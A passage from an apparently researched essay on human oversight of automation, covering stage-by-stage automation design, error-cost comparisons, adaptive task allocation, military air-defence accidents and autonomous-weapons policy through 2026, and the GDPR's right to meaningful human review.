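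Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the valve had failed while the computer guiding the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a computer that recommends the wrong step. Working automation might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve.

Wickens and colleagues had other objections. The awareness measure relied on operators' answers about which plant readings were important, and a well-trained person could give those answers without knowing the current readings. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference. Finally, the operators' ratings suggested that they felt more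 out of the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed this result too easily.

The point about the valve is the strongest of these, and it means the experiment can't be treated as a refutation. But plant owners have good reason to care about valve failures too, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed. More automation could plausibly make crews better at handling plant failures but worse at handling failures of the automation itself. Neither the student experiments nor the simulator study tested the same crews on both, and Wickens and colleagues accepted that how far the effect extends to real workplaces was still an open question.

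## Choosing automation stage by stage, 2000 to 2020

The experiments of the 1990s suggested that automation affects people differently depending on which part of a job the machine takes over. A designer may therefore want to automate some parts more than others, so a single level of automation for the whole system is of little help. In 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing a separate level for each part, and offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far.

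### Four stages, each with its own level

The model divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, illustrates these mostly with aircraft. If an engine catches fire during take-off, sensors may detect the fire at once, but the warning system can delay the alarm bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet. This is first-stage automation, because a machine controls what information reaches the pilots. At the second stage, a computer works out where the aircraft should begin its descent and marks the point with an arc on the map display. At the third, a collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb. The version Inagaki describes cannot move the controls, so the pilots carry out the fourth stage themselves and should start within five seconds.

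The silent fire bell is a reason to examine the early stages as closely as the decision itself. The pilots are still in charge, but for a few seconds they don't know about the fire. That is probably for the best during take-off, when a distraction could be more dangerous than a short delay. In an office, a similar filter determines which households a caseworker ever looks at.

Automating more of the last stage can help people do what they have already decided to do. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, were warned that they were about to hit the ground. They immediately applied full power but forgot to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full power and speed brakes together.

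To use the model, a designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and then evaluates the proposal twice. The first evaluation covers its effects on people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The second covers how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors could do. The designer adjusts the levels after each evaluation and repeats the process if necessary. The US air traffic panel had given similar advice in 1998, but the model turned it into a procedure that designers could apply to other systems.

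### The benefits office's new design

The imaginary benefits office could use the procedure on the software that flags suspicious claims.

| Stage | First proposal | Effect on caseworkers | Reliability and cost of errors | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software collects payroll and address records every night | Saves work that nobody could do by hand for 50,000 households | Some records belong to another person with the same name | Automatic, but caseworkers can see the original records and add what claimants tell them |
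| Analysing it | Software compares the records with each claim and flags discrepancies | Caseworkers stop assessing whole claims and lose the skill | The software misses some errors, and nobody looks at unflagged claims | Automatic, with the reason for each flag on screen. Caseworkers also assess a weekly sample of claims without seeing the software's result |
| Selecting a decision | Software proposes a suspension for the caseworker to approve (level 5) | Light workload, but caseworkers may approve without checking | A wrongful suspension leaves a family without money, while a wrongly dismissed flag costs the office a small overpayment | Software offers a few options and the caseworker chooses (level 3). It may dismiss a flag by itself if a corrected record removes the discrepancy |
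| Carrying it out | Software stops the payment and sends a letter at once | Saves typing, but staff forget how to issue payments by hand | A family that has already missed its rent cannot easily recover | Automatic after two days, during which the caseworker can cancel. Staff practise issuing payments by hand |

The decision stage changes most. The office starts with one level of automation for every decision but ends up treating suspensions and dismissals differently, because a mistake about a suspension does much more harm. A rule that put a human in the loop for every decision would require caseworkers to approve the harmless dismissals too, leaving them less time for the suspensions.

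Another office could follow the same steps and keep level 5. The model gives no rule for weighing a lighter workload against more complacency, and a manager with a long backlog will weigh them differently from a claimant's lawyer. The model is therefore less objective than its authors suggested. It is still useful because the designer has to give an answer for each stage, and other people can dispute those answers.

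The stages also overlap in practice. If the software shows a risk score of 94 in red beside a household's name, it is formally only analysing information, but caseworkers may well read the score as advice to suspend. An office that lowers the automation of its decisions has to make sure that caseworkers don't still treat the analysis as a recommendation. The meta-analysis of failure recovery also gives only weak support for treating the boundary between analysis and decision as the critical one.

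### Comparing the cost of errors

The second evaluation asks about reliability and harm but does not combine them. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, did this for the narrower task of detecting a failure. Their method requires the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. A simple version counts only the costs of errors:

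cost = p(1 − H)M + (1 − p)FA

Here p is the probability of a failure at any one check. H is the hit rate, the share of failures detected, and M is the cost of missing one. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of normal checks that produce an alarm, and A is the cost of each false alarm. The first half of the formula gives the average cost of misses, and the second half the average cost of false alarms.

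Suppose an engineer has to choose whether an operator or a machine will watch a pump. A missed failure costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 20. The operator detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal checks. The machine detects 98% of failures but raises a false alarm on 10% of normal checks.

| Average cost per check | Operator | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at 1% of checks | 1.00 + 0.99 = 1.99 | 0.20 + 1.98 = 2.18 |
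| Failure at 2% of checks | 2.00 + 0.98 = 2.98 | 0.40 + 1.96 = 2.36 |

The operator costs less if the pump is failing at 1% of checks, and the machine costs less at 2%. If p is the share of checks at which the pump is failing, using the machine saves 80p in misses but adds 1 − p in false alarms, so the costs are equal when p = 1/81, or about 1.2%. The Fitts list could not provide this answer, because neither the operator's ability nor the machine's changes between the two rows of the table.

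The costs matter as much as the failure rate. Suppose the benefits office uses the same error rates to choose between caseworkers and software for detecting overpaid claims, and a missed overpayment also costs 1,000. A false alarm here is a wrongful suspension. If the office counts only the 20 it spends correcting each one, the software is cheaper when more than one claim in 81 is overpaid. If it also counts the household's hardship, for a total of 100, the software is cheaper only when more than one in 17 is overpaid. The office has to decide whose losses to count before it can use the formula, and that decision may determine whether it chooses caseworkers or software.

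Expected value is an average, so it can also look acceptable when there is a small chance of disaster. Sheridan and Parasuraman therefore discussed some other criteria. For example, a plant that could not survive a single missed failure might choose whichever option missed fewer failures, regardless of the consequences of false alarms.

### When the person sees the machine's answer

The formula compares a person working alone with a machine working alone. But in most forms of human review, the machine answers first and the person decides whether to accept the answer.

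Suppose the plant asks its operator to check the machine's alarms, and the pump is failing at 1% of checks. If the operator's errors were independent of the machine's, the pair would act on 88.2% of failures (0.98 × 0.90) and 0.5% of normal checks (0.10 × 0.05). The average cost would be 1.28, well below that of either alone. But if the operator approves every alarm, the pair makes the same errors as the machine, and the cost is 2.18 plus the operator's wages. An engineer who has tested the operator and the machine separately cannot tell which result to expect.

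The operator may also trust the machine too little. Only about one alarm in eleven is real in this example, because normal checks are far more common than failures. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 paper by Wickens, warns that people may start to ignore a system that gives many false alarms. If the operator had no other way to notice a failure and ignored half the alarms at random, the plant would miss 51% of failures. The cost would rise to 6.09, about three times that of using either the operator or the machine alone.

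Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the operator and the alarm mathematically as two imperfect, partly correlated sources of information. They found that the threshold at which the alarm performs best by itself, which designers usually choose, was not best for the pair, because the pair's performance depended heavily on how the operator's way of monitoring interacted with the threshold. A supplier's accuracy figures for its software are therefore a poor guide to how well an office will do when its staff use it.

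Error rates can also change over time. Tan and colleagues describe "silent reliability degradation", in which automation gets worse without any explicit sign, and operators have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors while working. In the benefits office, this could happen if a large employer changed the format of its payroll records. Operators may get worse too. Someone whose hit rate was 90% when doing the job every day may have a lower one after five years of approving alarms.

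### Moving tasks during operation

A designer can let the division of work change while the system is running. In adaptive allocation, tasks move between person and machine according to rules intended to improve safety, performance or workload.

Inagaki traces the idea to a 1974 University of Illinois project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, which the US Air Force sponsored. The researchers found that a pilot and a computer could each choose a reasonable course of action and still conflict. William Rouse, who developed the idea, recalled that frustration with lists like Fitts's led to the question of why a task should be assigned to only the person or only the computer if either could do it acceptably.

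Airline pilots already change what they automate during a flight. They usually control both direction and height during take-off, may let the automation control height during the climb, and often hand over both while cruising. They may take back one or both for landing. An aircraft that permanently assigned each job to either the pilot or the computer would be impractical.

Some transfers are not adaptive in Inagaki's sense. If strong winds force a crew to switch to a runway that has no equipment for automatic landings, the pilots have to take over the flying because they have no alternative. The transfer is not meant to balance their workload, and it gives them more to do at a difficult moment.

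An adaptive system needs something to trigger the transfer of work between person and machine. An event such as an alarm is easy to detect, but it may overwhelm one operator and hardly trouble another. Measurements such as heart rate or pupil size track the individual's workload more closely, but some people object to constant monitoring, and a measurement may show overload only after it has begun. A model of the operator could predict overload earlier, but only if it is accurate enough.

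Frequent transfers of control can themselves cause problems. In a 1995 experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. An operator may also misunderstand what the machine is doing. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, a pilot accidentally put an Airbus A300's autopilot into the mode for abandoning a landing, then tried to land anyway. The pilot pushed the nose down while the autopilot pushed it up, each with increasing force, and the aircraft eventually stalled and crashed.

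### Who has authority to move them

When only the operator can transfer a task, the operator stays in command, as Charles Billings wanted. Rouse objected that people need help most when they are too busy to ask for it, and that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably manage without one.

The experiments that Inagaki reviewed gave some support to both views. In one, people managed a second task more efficiently when they could choose when to automate the first. In another, having that choice helped people less if their workload changed suddenly. Tired participants were also less likely to turn on the automation when they should have.

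Inagaki analysed the problem mathematically for one decision, whether to abandon a take-off after an engine failure. Pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1. At or above V1, they should take off and then make an emergency landing. They have only a second or two to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

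Inagaki compared the expected losses from wrong and late decisions and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it well below V1, and the computer should have it just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Who should have it at speeds in between depends on the situation.

The proof depends on the model's assumptions about false alerts, pilots' judgments and the cost of mistakes. A designer could also try to make the decision easier for the pilot by changing the display. The usual message, "Engine failure", means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, so the display could show "Abort" or "Go" instead. But in experiments, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could move between pilot and computer.

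This is a good reason to let a machine take over when waiting is dangerous, but it does not apply to the benefits office, where a delay usually leaves the household with its money. If the office let its software suspend payments automatically whenever more than 500 flags were waiting, it would remove the caseworker's approval on the days when staff had the least time to notice mistakes. A safer rule would make the software raise fewer flags until the caseworkers caught up.

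### Dekker and Woods's objection

All of these methods start from the question of who should do what. Dekker and Woods (2002) argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that this was the wrong question. In their view, designers were treating people and machines as interchangeable parts, as if they could automate one task without changing the rest of the job. But automation changes the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. Using a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses that the designer may not foresee, so the computer's strengths do not simply replace human weaknesses. Dekker and Woods proposed a different question about people and automation: "How do we make them get along together?"

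The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 illustrates their point. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs the accident from the crew's perspective. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, and indicated the change with a brief beep and small letters on its display. The autopilot followed these estimates while wind and currents pushed the ship sideways. More than a day later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course.

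A designer comparing the abilities of people and machines would have had good reason to let the receiver calculate the ship's position. But the officers' checks on the ship's course then depended on the receiver too. They regularly plotted its position readings on a chart, and these matched the planned route because the autopilot was steering by the same wrong estimate. The officers could detect the error only by also using an independent source, such as a buoy they had positively identified.

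Dekker and Woods concluded that developers should stop asking who does what and make automated systems good "team players". Engineers replied that somebody still has to decide what to automate. On the *Royal Majesty*, either the receiver or an officer had to work out the ship's position, however well they cooperated. Lintern, in *Work-focused analysis and design*, accepted that such critics had raised real problems but warned that their solutions could cripple the discipline. De Winter and Dodou report that Lintern also thought researchers who gave up a concrete interest in allocating tasks could not expect engineers to take them seriously. Sheridan added that nobody had yet explained human–machine cooperation in terms people could use.

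Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that the critics had caricatured their model. Their complaint was partly fair, because their 2000 paper had already said that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and their procedure begins with the effects on people. But the procedure covers effects that researchers already know to look for. A designer could have considered workload, awareness, complacency and skill on the *Royal Majesty* without realising that the officers' regular check would compare the receiver's estimate with itself.

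The two camps also disagreed about the concepts behind the procedure. In 2002 and 2004, Dekker and two co-authors, Woods and Erik Hollnagel, described situation awareness, mental workload and trust as "folk models" without a strong scientific basis. The 2008 reply cited many experiments that had measured all three. The dispute continued in 2024, when Joost de Winter, who had defended the Fitts list in 2011, cited the critique of situation awareness in a paper with Yke Bauke Eisma. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accused them of cherry-picking and called the critique "thoroughly debunked". De Winter and Eisma had also cited findings that measures of situation awareness correlate poorly with performance. If those findings are right, a designer who improves people's awareness scores cannot assume that those people will handle a failure better.

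Later work accepts part of the criticism without abandoning allocation. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who saw allocation as exploring the trade-offs between designs. The 2024 paper adds that designers need to consider trust, the quality of the resulting jobs and how people divide work among themselves. This position seems the most sensible, because designers have to allocate tasks but can first test how each division would change the job.

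### What a level can predict

Researchers also criticized the scales of automation, including some who had helped develop them. In 2018 a research journal devoted a special issue to methods for studying how people work with automation. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a paper by David Kaber, Mica Endsley's collaborator in the 1990s, on the assumptions behind level scales.

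Kaber suggested that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, who already doubted that laboratory results applied to professional crews, agreed with much of this in their published response.

The best level of automation is hard to identify partly because it depends on which outcome matters most, such as speed or the operator's workload. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant and compared automation levels 5, 6 and 7. The tasks were completed fastest at level 6, but the operator's mental workload was lowest at level 7.

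A single scale from human to machine also implies that automation increases only as human control decreases. Power steering is a counterexample, because it does much of the physical work while the driver still chooses the direction. Inagaki calls this "extension", meaning that the machine increases what the person can do.

Engineers still use level scales. Ruscio and colleagues (2024) describe some with a single dimension and others that, like the 2000 model, set a level for each stage of a task. A level can be convenient for recording whether a system waits for approval or acts unless someone objects, but it is much less useful for predicting how well people will supervise the system. To find out whether caseworkers would notice wrong flags, the benefits office would have to plant some in their queue and count how many they caught.

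## Human judgment over the use of weapons, 1988 to 2026

A mistaken missile strike cannot be undone, as a wrongly stopped payment usually can. Air defence crews also have much less time than caseworkers, because an incoming missile may arrive within a minute. Engineers therefore automated air defences early. By 2016, more than thirty countries had air defences that could fire by themselves under human supervision, according to a figure that Crootof and colleagues cite. Accidents in 1988 and 2003 led governments to make policy on the design of such systems.

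### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft and guided the ship's missiles. Crews could set Aegis to fire by itself, but the captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat.

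The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with recordings from the Aegis radar system. Its conclusion differed from the common account, repeated by Jones, in which the system identified the airliner as an enemy and nobody in the crew was willing to challenge it.

| | What Aegis recorded | What operators reported before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
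| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification code | A type that civilian aircraft use | A code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The wrong code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had pointed the identification-code reader at the airport and seems to have left it pointed there as the airliner flew away.

The mistake about height is harder to explain. Aegis displayed height as a number on a small screen and did not show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember the last figure and compare. The large screens in front of the captain did not show height. Fogarty thought stress and the early report of a fighter had led some of the crew to distort later readings to fit what they expected. Some later analysts suspect a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old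 one for a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descent.

An officer warned aloud that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the warning. He was in the loop, since the ship would not have fired without his order. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed but recommended showing altitude on the large screens. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress.

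### The Patriot incidents

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had probably failed, and the battery had no working link to other units that might have recognised it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but the board thought the computer would probably have corrected itself if they had waited.

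Soon afterwards an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on, fired at what turned out to be another Patriot battery. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 the system had also mistaken for a missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had been ordered to make their launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In Baum and Laux's terms, the crew seem to have thought they were still a gate when they were only a switch, which they had no time to use.

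The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had faced nine missile attacks during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If every flight had passed a battery and the computer had mistaken only one in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, compared with nine real attacks. The board thought largely automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for, but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

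The *Vincennes* crew should have believed their computer, while the crew that shot down the Tornado trusted theirs too much, which psychologists would call automation bias. No single piece of advice about how far to trust the machine would have prevented both kinds of accident. Both crews needed a quick way to check one piece of evidence against another.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a policy on autonomy in weapons issued that November, required designs to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its replacement, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps that clause. The 2023 version aims to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements" and lists faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, though it mentions neither the *Vincennes*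 nor the Patriot incidents.

Several of its duties address what went wrong in 1988 and 2003:

- Trained operators must readily understand the controls, including which actions they have to take and which the system will take.
- The system must give clear feedback on its status, and operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off.
- The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test again after changes.
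- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment over the use of force.

Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They check the design, the test plans and the legal review.

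None of this strictly requires a human in the loop. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and it sets out how officials may approve one. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, so it needs a human decision before it can attack. The operator of an "operator-supervised" weapon can stop an attack but is not needed to start it. For other autonomous weapons, a commander might exercise judgment in advance by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target. Reviewers must consider human judgment in planning as well as in use, which allows this reading.

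The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, if their targets are equipment and not people. Such defence is the main job of Aegis and Patriot. The exemption is reasonable because requiring approval of every shot could leave a ship defenceless against twenty missiles. But the accidents involved systems of the same kind, and without senior review the public has to rely on the ordinary testing and training rules. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

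Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that "appropriate levels" of human judgment has no agreed definition. The United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague deliberately, because the right level changes with the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision of Directive 3000.09 for keeping such ambiguities. The American argument is reasonable, since a crew facing an incoming missile cannot deliberate like one planning an attack on a convoy. But when a standard varies this much, outsiders need to see how officials apply it, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

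The boundaries between the categories are also uncertain. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. The formation counts as a specific target group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Just Security argues that if the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person selected.

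The same hardware can fall into different categories depending on how a military uses it. The company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which would put that person in the loop. An observer could not tell from watching the drone fly whether its operator was in the loop or on it.

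### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline fell in early September, but news outlets do not appear to have reported a new version by early December. A new version could exist anyway, since DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has shared little information about the directive.

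The memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. Supervision by a person on the loop could meet that definition, and so perhaps could an analyst's correction of the system after an attack. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for meeting their legal obligations but does not specify how much time or information they must have.

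### Meaningful human control

In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group that works to limit the harm weapons cause, began calling for a stricter standard, "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. "Meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where a person just presses a button whenever a light comes on. Diplomats soon adopted the phrase, partly because governments that disagreed about what to ban could all support it.

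The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility, on which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. From this they derived two conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The whole system, including its people, must respond to the moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
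2. **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The Tornado shootdown fails the tracking condition. Everyone who designed or commanded the battery would have considered it decisive that the aircraft was friendly, but neither the computer nor the crew responded to that fact. It is less clear whether the shootdown meets the tracing condition. A crew trained to trust the computer may not have understood how it could fail, although the officers who set up the training might have.

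On this account, having a person approve every shot is neither enough nor always necessary. A defence system that reliably attacked only incoming missiles, under a commander who understood its limits, could meet both conditions while firing by itself. Many campaigners would accept such a system for use against missiles but not against people. Even if a weapon identified enemy soldiers with perfect accuracy, they would object that a machine should not decide to kill a human being. The two conditions do not fully capture this argument about dignity. The conditions are also hard to turn into a treaty, because an inspector would have to establish what people understood as well as what the weapon did.

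### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. At its review conference in November 2026, most participating governments wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement, but the conference did not agree to do so, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 128 member states instead told a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

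Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m., the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold, who favours a treaty, argues that states must now seek one elsewhere. The Swiss chair called the result a significant step forward, because consensus had ruled out an immediate mandate for a treaty.

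Supporters of a binding rule argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that any talks must also consider states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that the United States may feel compelled to develop such weapons if its rivals do.

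Existing law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it does not specify how long an operator must have to consider a target or what information the operator must see. Verification is a more serious problem for a treaty. If changing one software setting can remove the need for an operator's approval, as the Altius case suggests, a state could comply during an inspection and change the setting in wartime. A treaty could still influence what companies build and what officers order, but its supporters cannot promise that it would work like a limit on the number of missiles.

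### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, targeting software made by Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many people working at once could have spent much longer on each.

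Press reports citing US officials blame this strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

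The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know whether software proposed the school as a target, what it displayed, who checked the target, how long they had or whether they looked at recent images. A person may well have approved the strike, but that would not answer these questions. If the reviewer used the same outdated records as the software, the review could have repeated the error, as the officers' checks did on the *Royal Majesty*. The Navy published Fogarty's findings within seven weeks of the *Vincennes* shootdown. Without the recordings, people might still believe that Aegis had shown a diving fighter.

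Directive 3000.09 may also cover only part of such a case, because it applies only to weapon systems, and software that suggests targets to planners may not count as one. CSIS argues the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had already sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

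The restriction on weapons would have been stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, which allows autonomous weapons after review. Supporters of the restriction can argue that a developer may know more than a commander about where its model fails, and that "appropriate levels" is a weak commitment by itself. The government can argue that elected officials and the military chain of command should decide how to fight, and that forces cannot depend on software that a supplier might withdraw or alter. The June memorandum adopted the government's position and requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets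 Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this provision is widely seen as a response to the dispute.

The courts have considered whether the government could lawfully label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which does not settle how much human judgment a weapon needs. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the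 law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

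## The European and British right to human involvement, 2016 to 2026

The Pentagon has deliberately left vague how much human judgment a weapon needs. European courts and data protection authorities have had to be more specific about loans, jobs and benefits, because a decision may be unlawful if no person took a real part in it. They apply Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Its predecessor, Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, had produced hardly any court cases, but a company that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

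### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision if three conditions hold:

- **An organisation makes a decision about them.** The GDPR does not define the word. Its preamble gives the examples of refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention.
- **The decision rests solely on automated processing.** The 1995 rule covered only processing that evaluated someone's personal aspects, such as reliability. Article 22 includes such profiling but does not require it.
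- **The decision has a legal effect on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.** Stopping a welfare payment has a legal effect. Rejecting a job application usually does not, but it may affect the applicant just as much.

An organisation may leave such a decision to software only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information, such as health records.

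These exceptions are narrower than they look. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the EU's national data protection authorities wrote that a company relying on the contract exception must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to remove the irrelevant ones. That argument would be hard to make for only forty applications. Consent is also difficult to rely on at work, because an employee who fears losing a job cannot freely refuse.

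A company that uses the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which Article 22 does not specify. The preamble mentions human intervention for these decisions too, but a preamble is not legally binding by itself.

To let its software suspend payments alone, the imaginary benefits office would have to use this last route and rely on a law allowing it. The office has no contract with its 50,000 households, and a family that needs the money cannot freely refuse consent. A borrower whose bank refuses a loan by computer therefore has a more explicit right to human involvement than a family whose benefits stop.

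### More than a token gesture

An organisation can avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, so the authorities had to define what counts as human involvement. In their guidelines, they warn companies not to fabricate it. The review must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

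The caseworker who signs two hundred suspensions a day fails this test, despite being what Baum and Laux call a gate. An eight-hour day leaves less than two and a half minutes for each household, too little to read a file and phone the claimant. The clerk who announces a decision but cannot change it fails for lack of authority. A senior manager might have the authority but see only a risk score and none of the records behind it.

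The test works less well for a reviewer who has everything necessary and still follows the machine. The students Linda Skitka studied did this even with accurate instruments in front of them. In 2019 Reuben Binns and Valeria Gallo, writing for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, named automation bias and reviewers' inability to interpret the system's output as the two main reasons why human review might not be meaningful. The ICO's later guidance warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The drafters of the 1995 rule had not cited human factors research, but by then it had reached at least one regulator.

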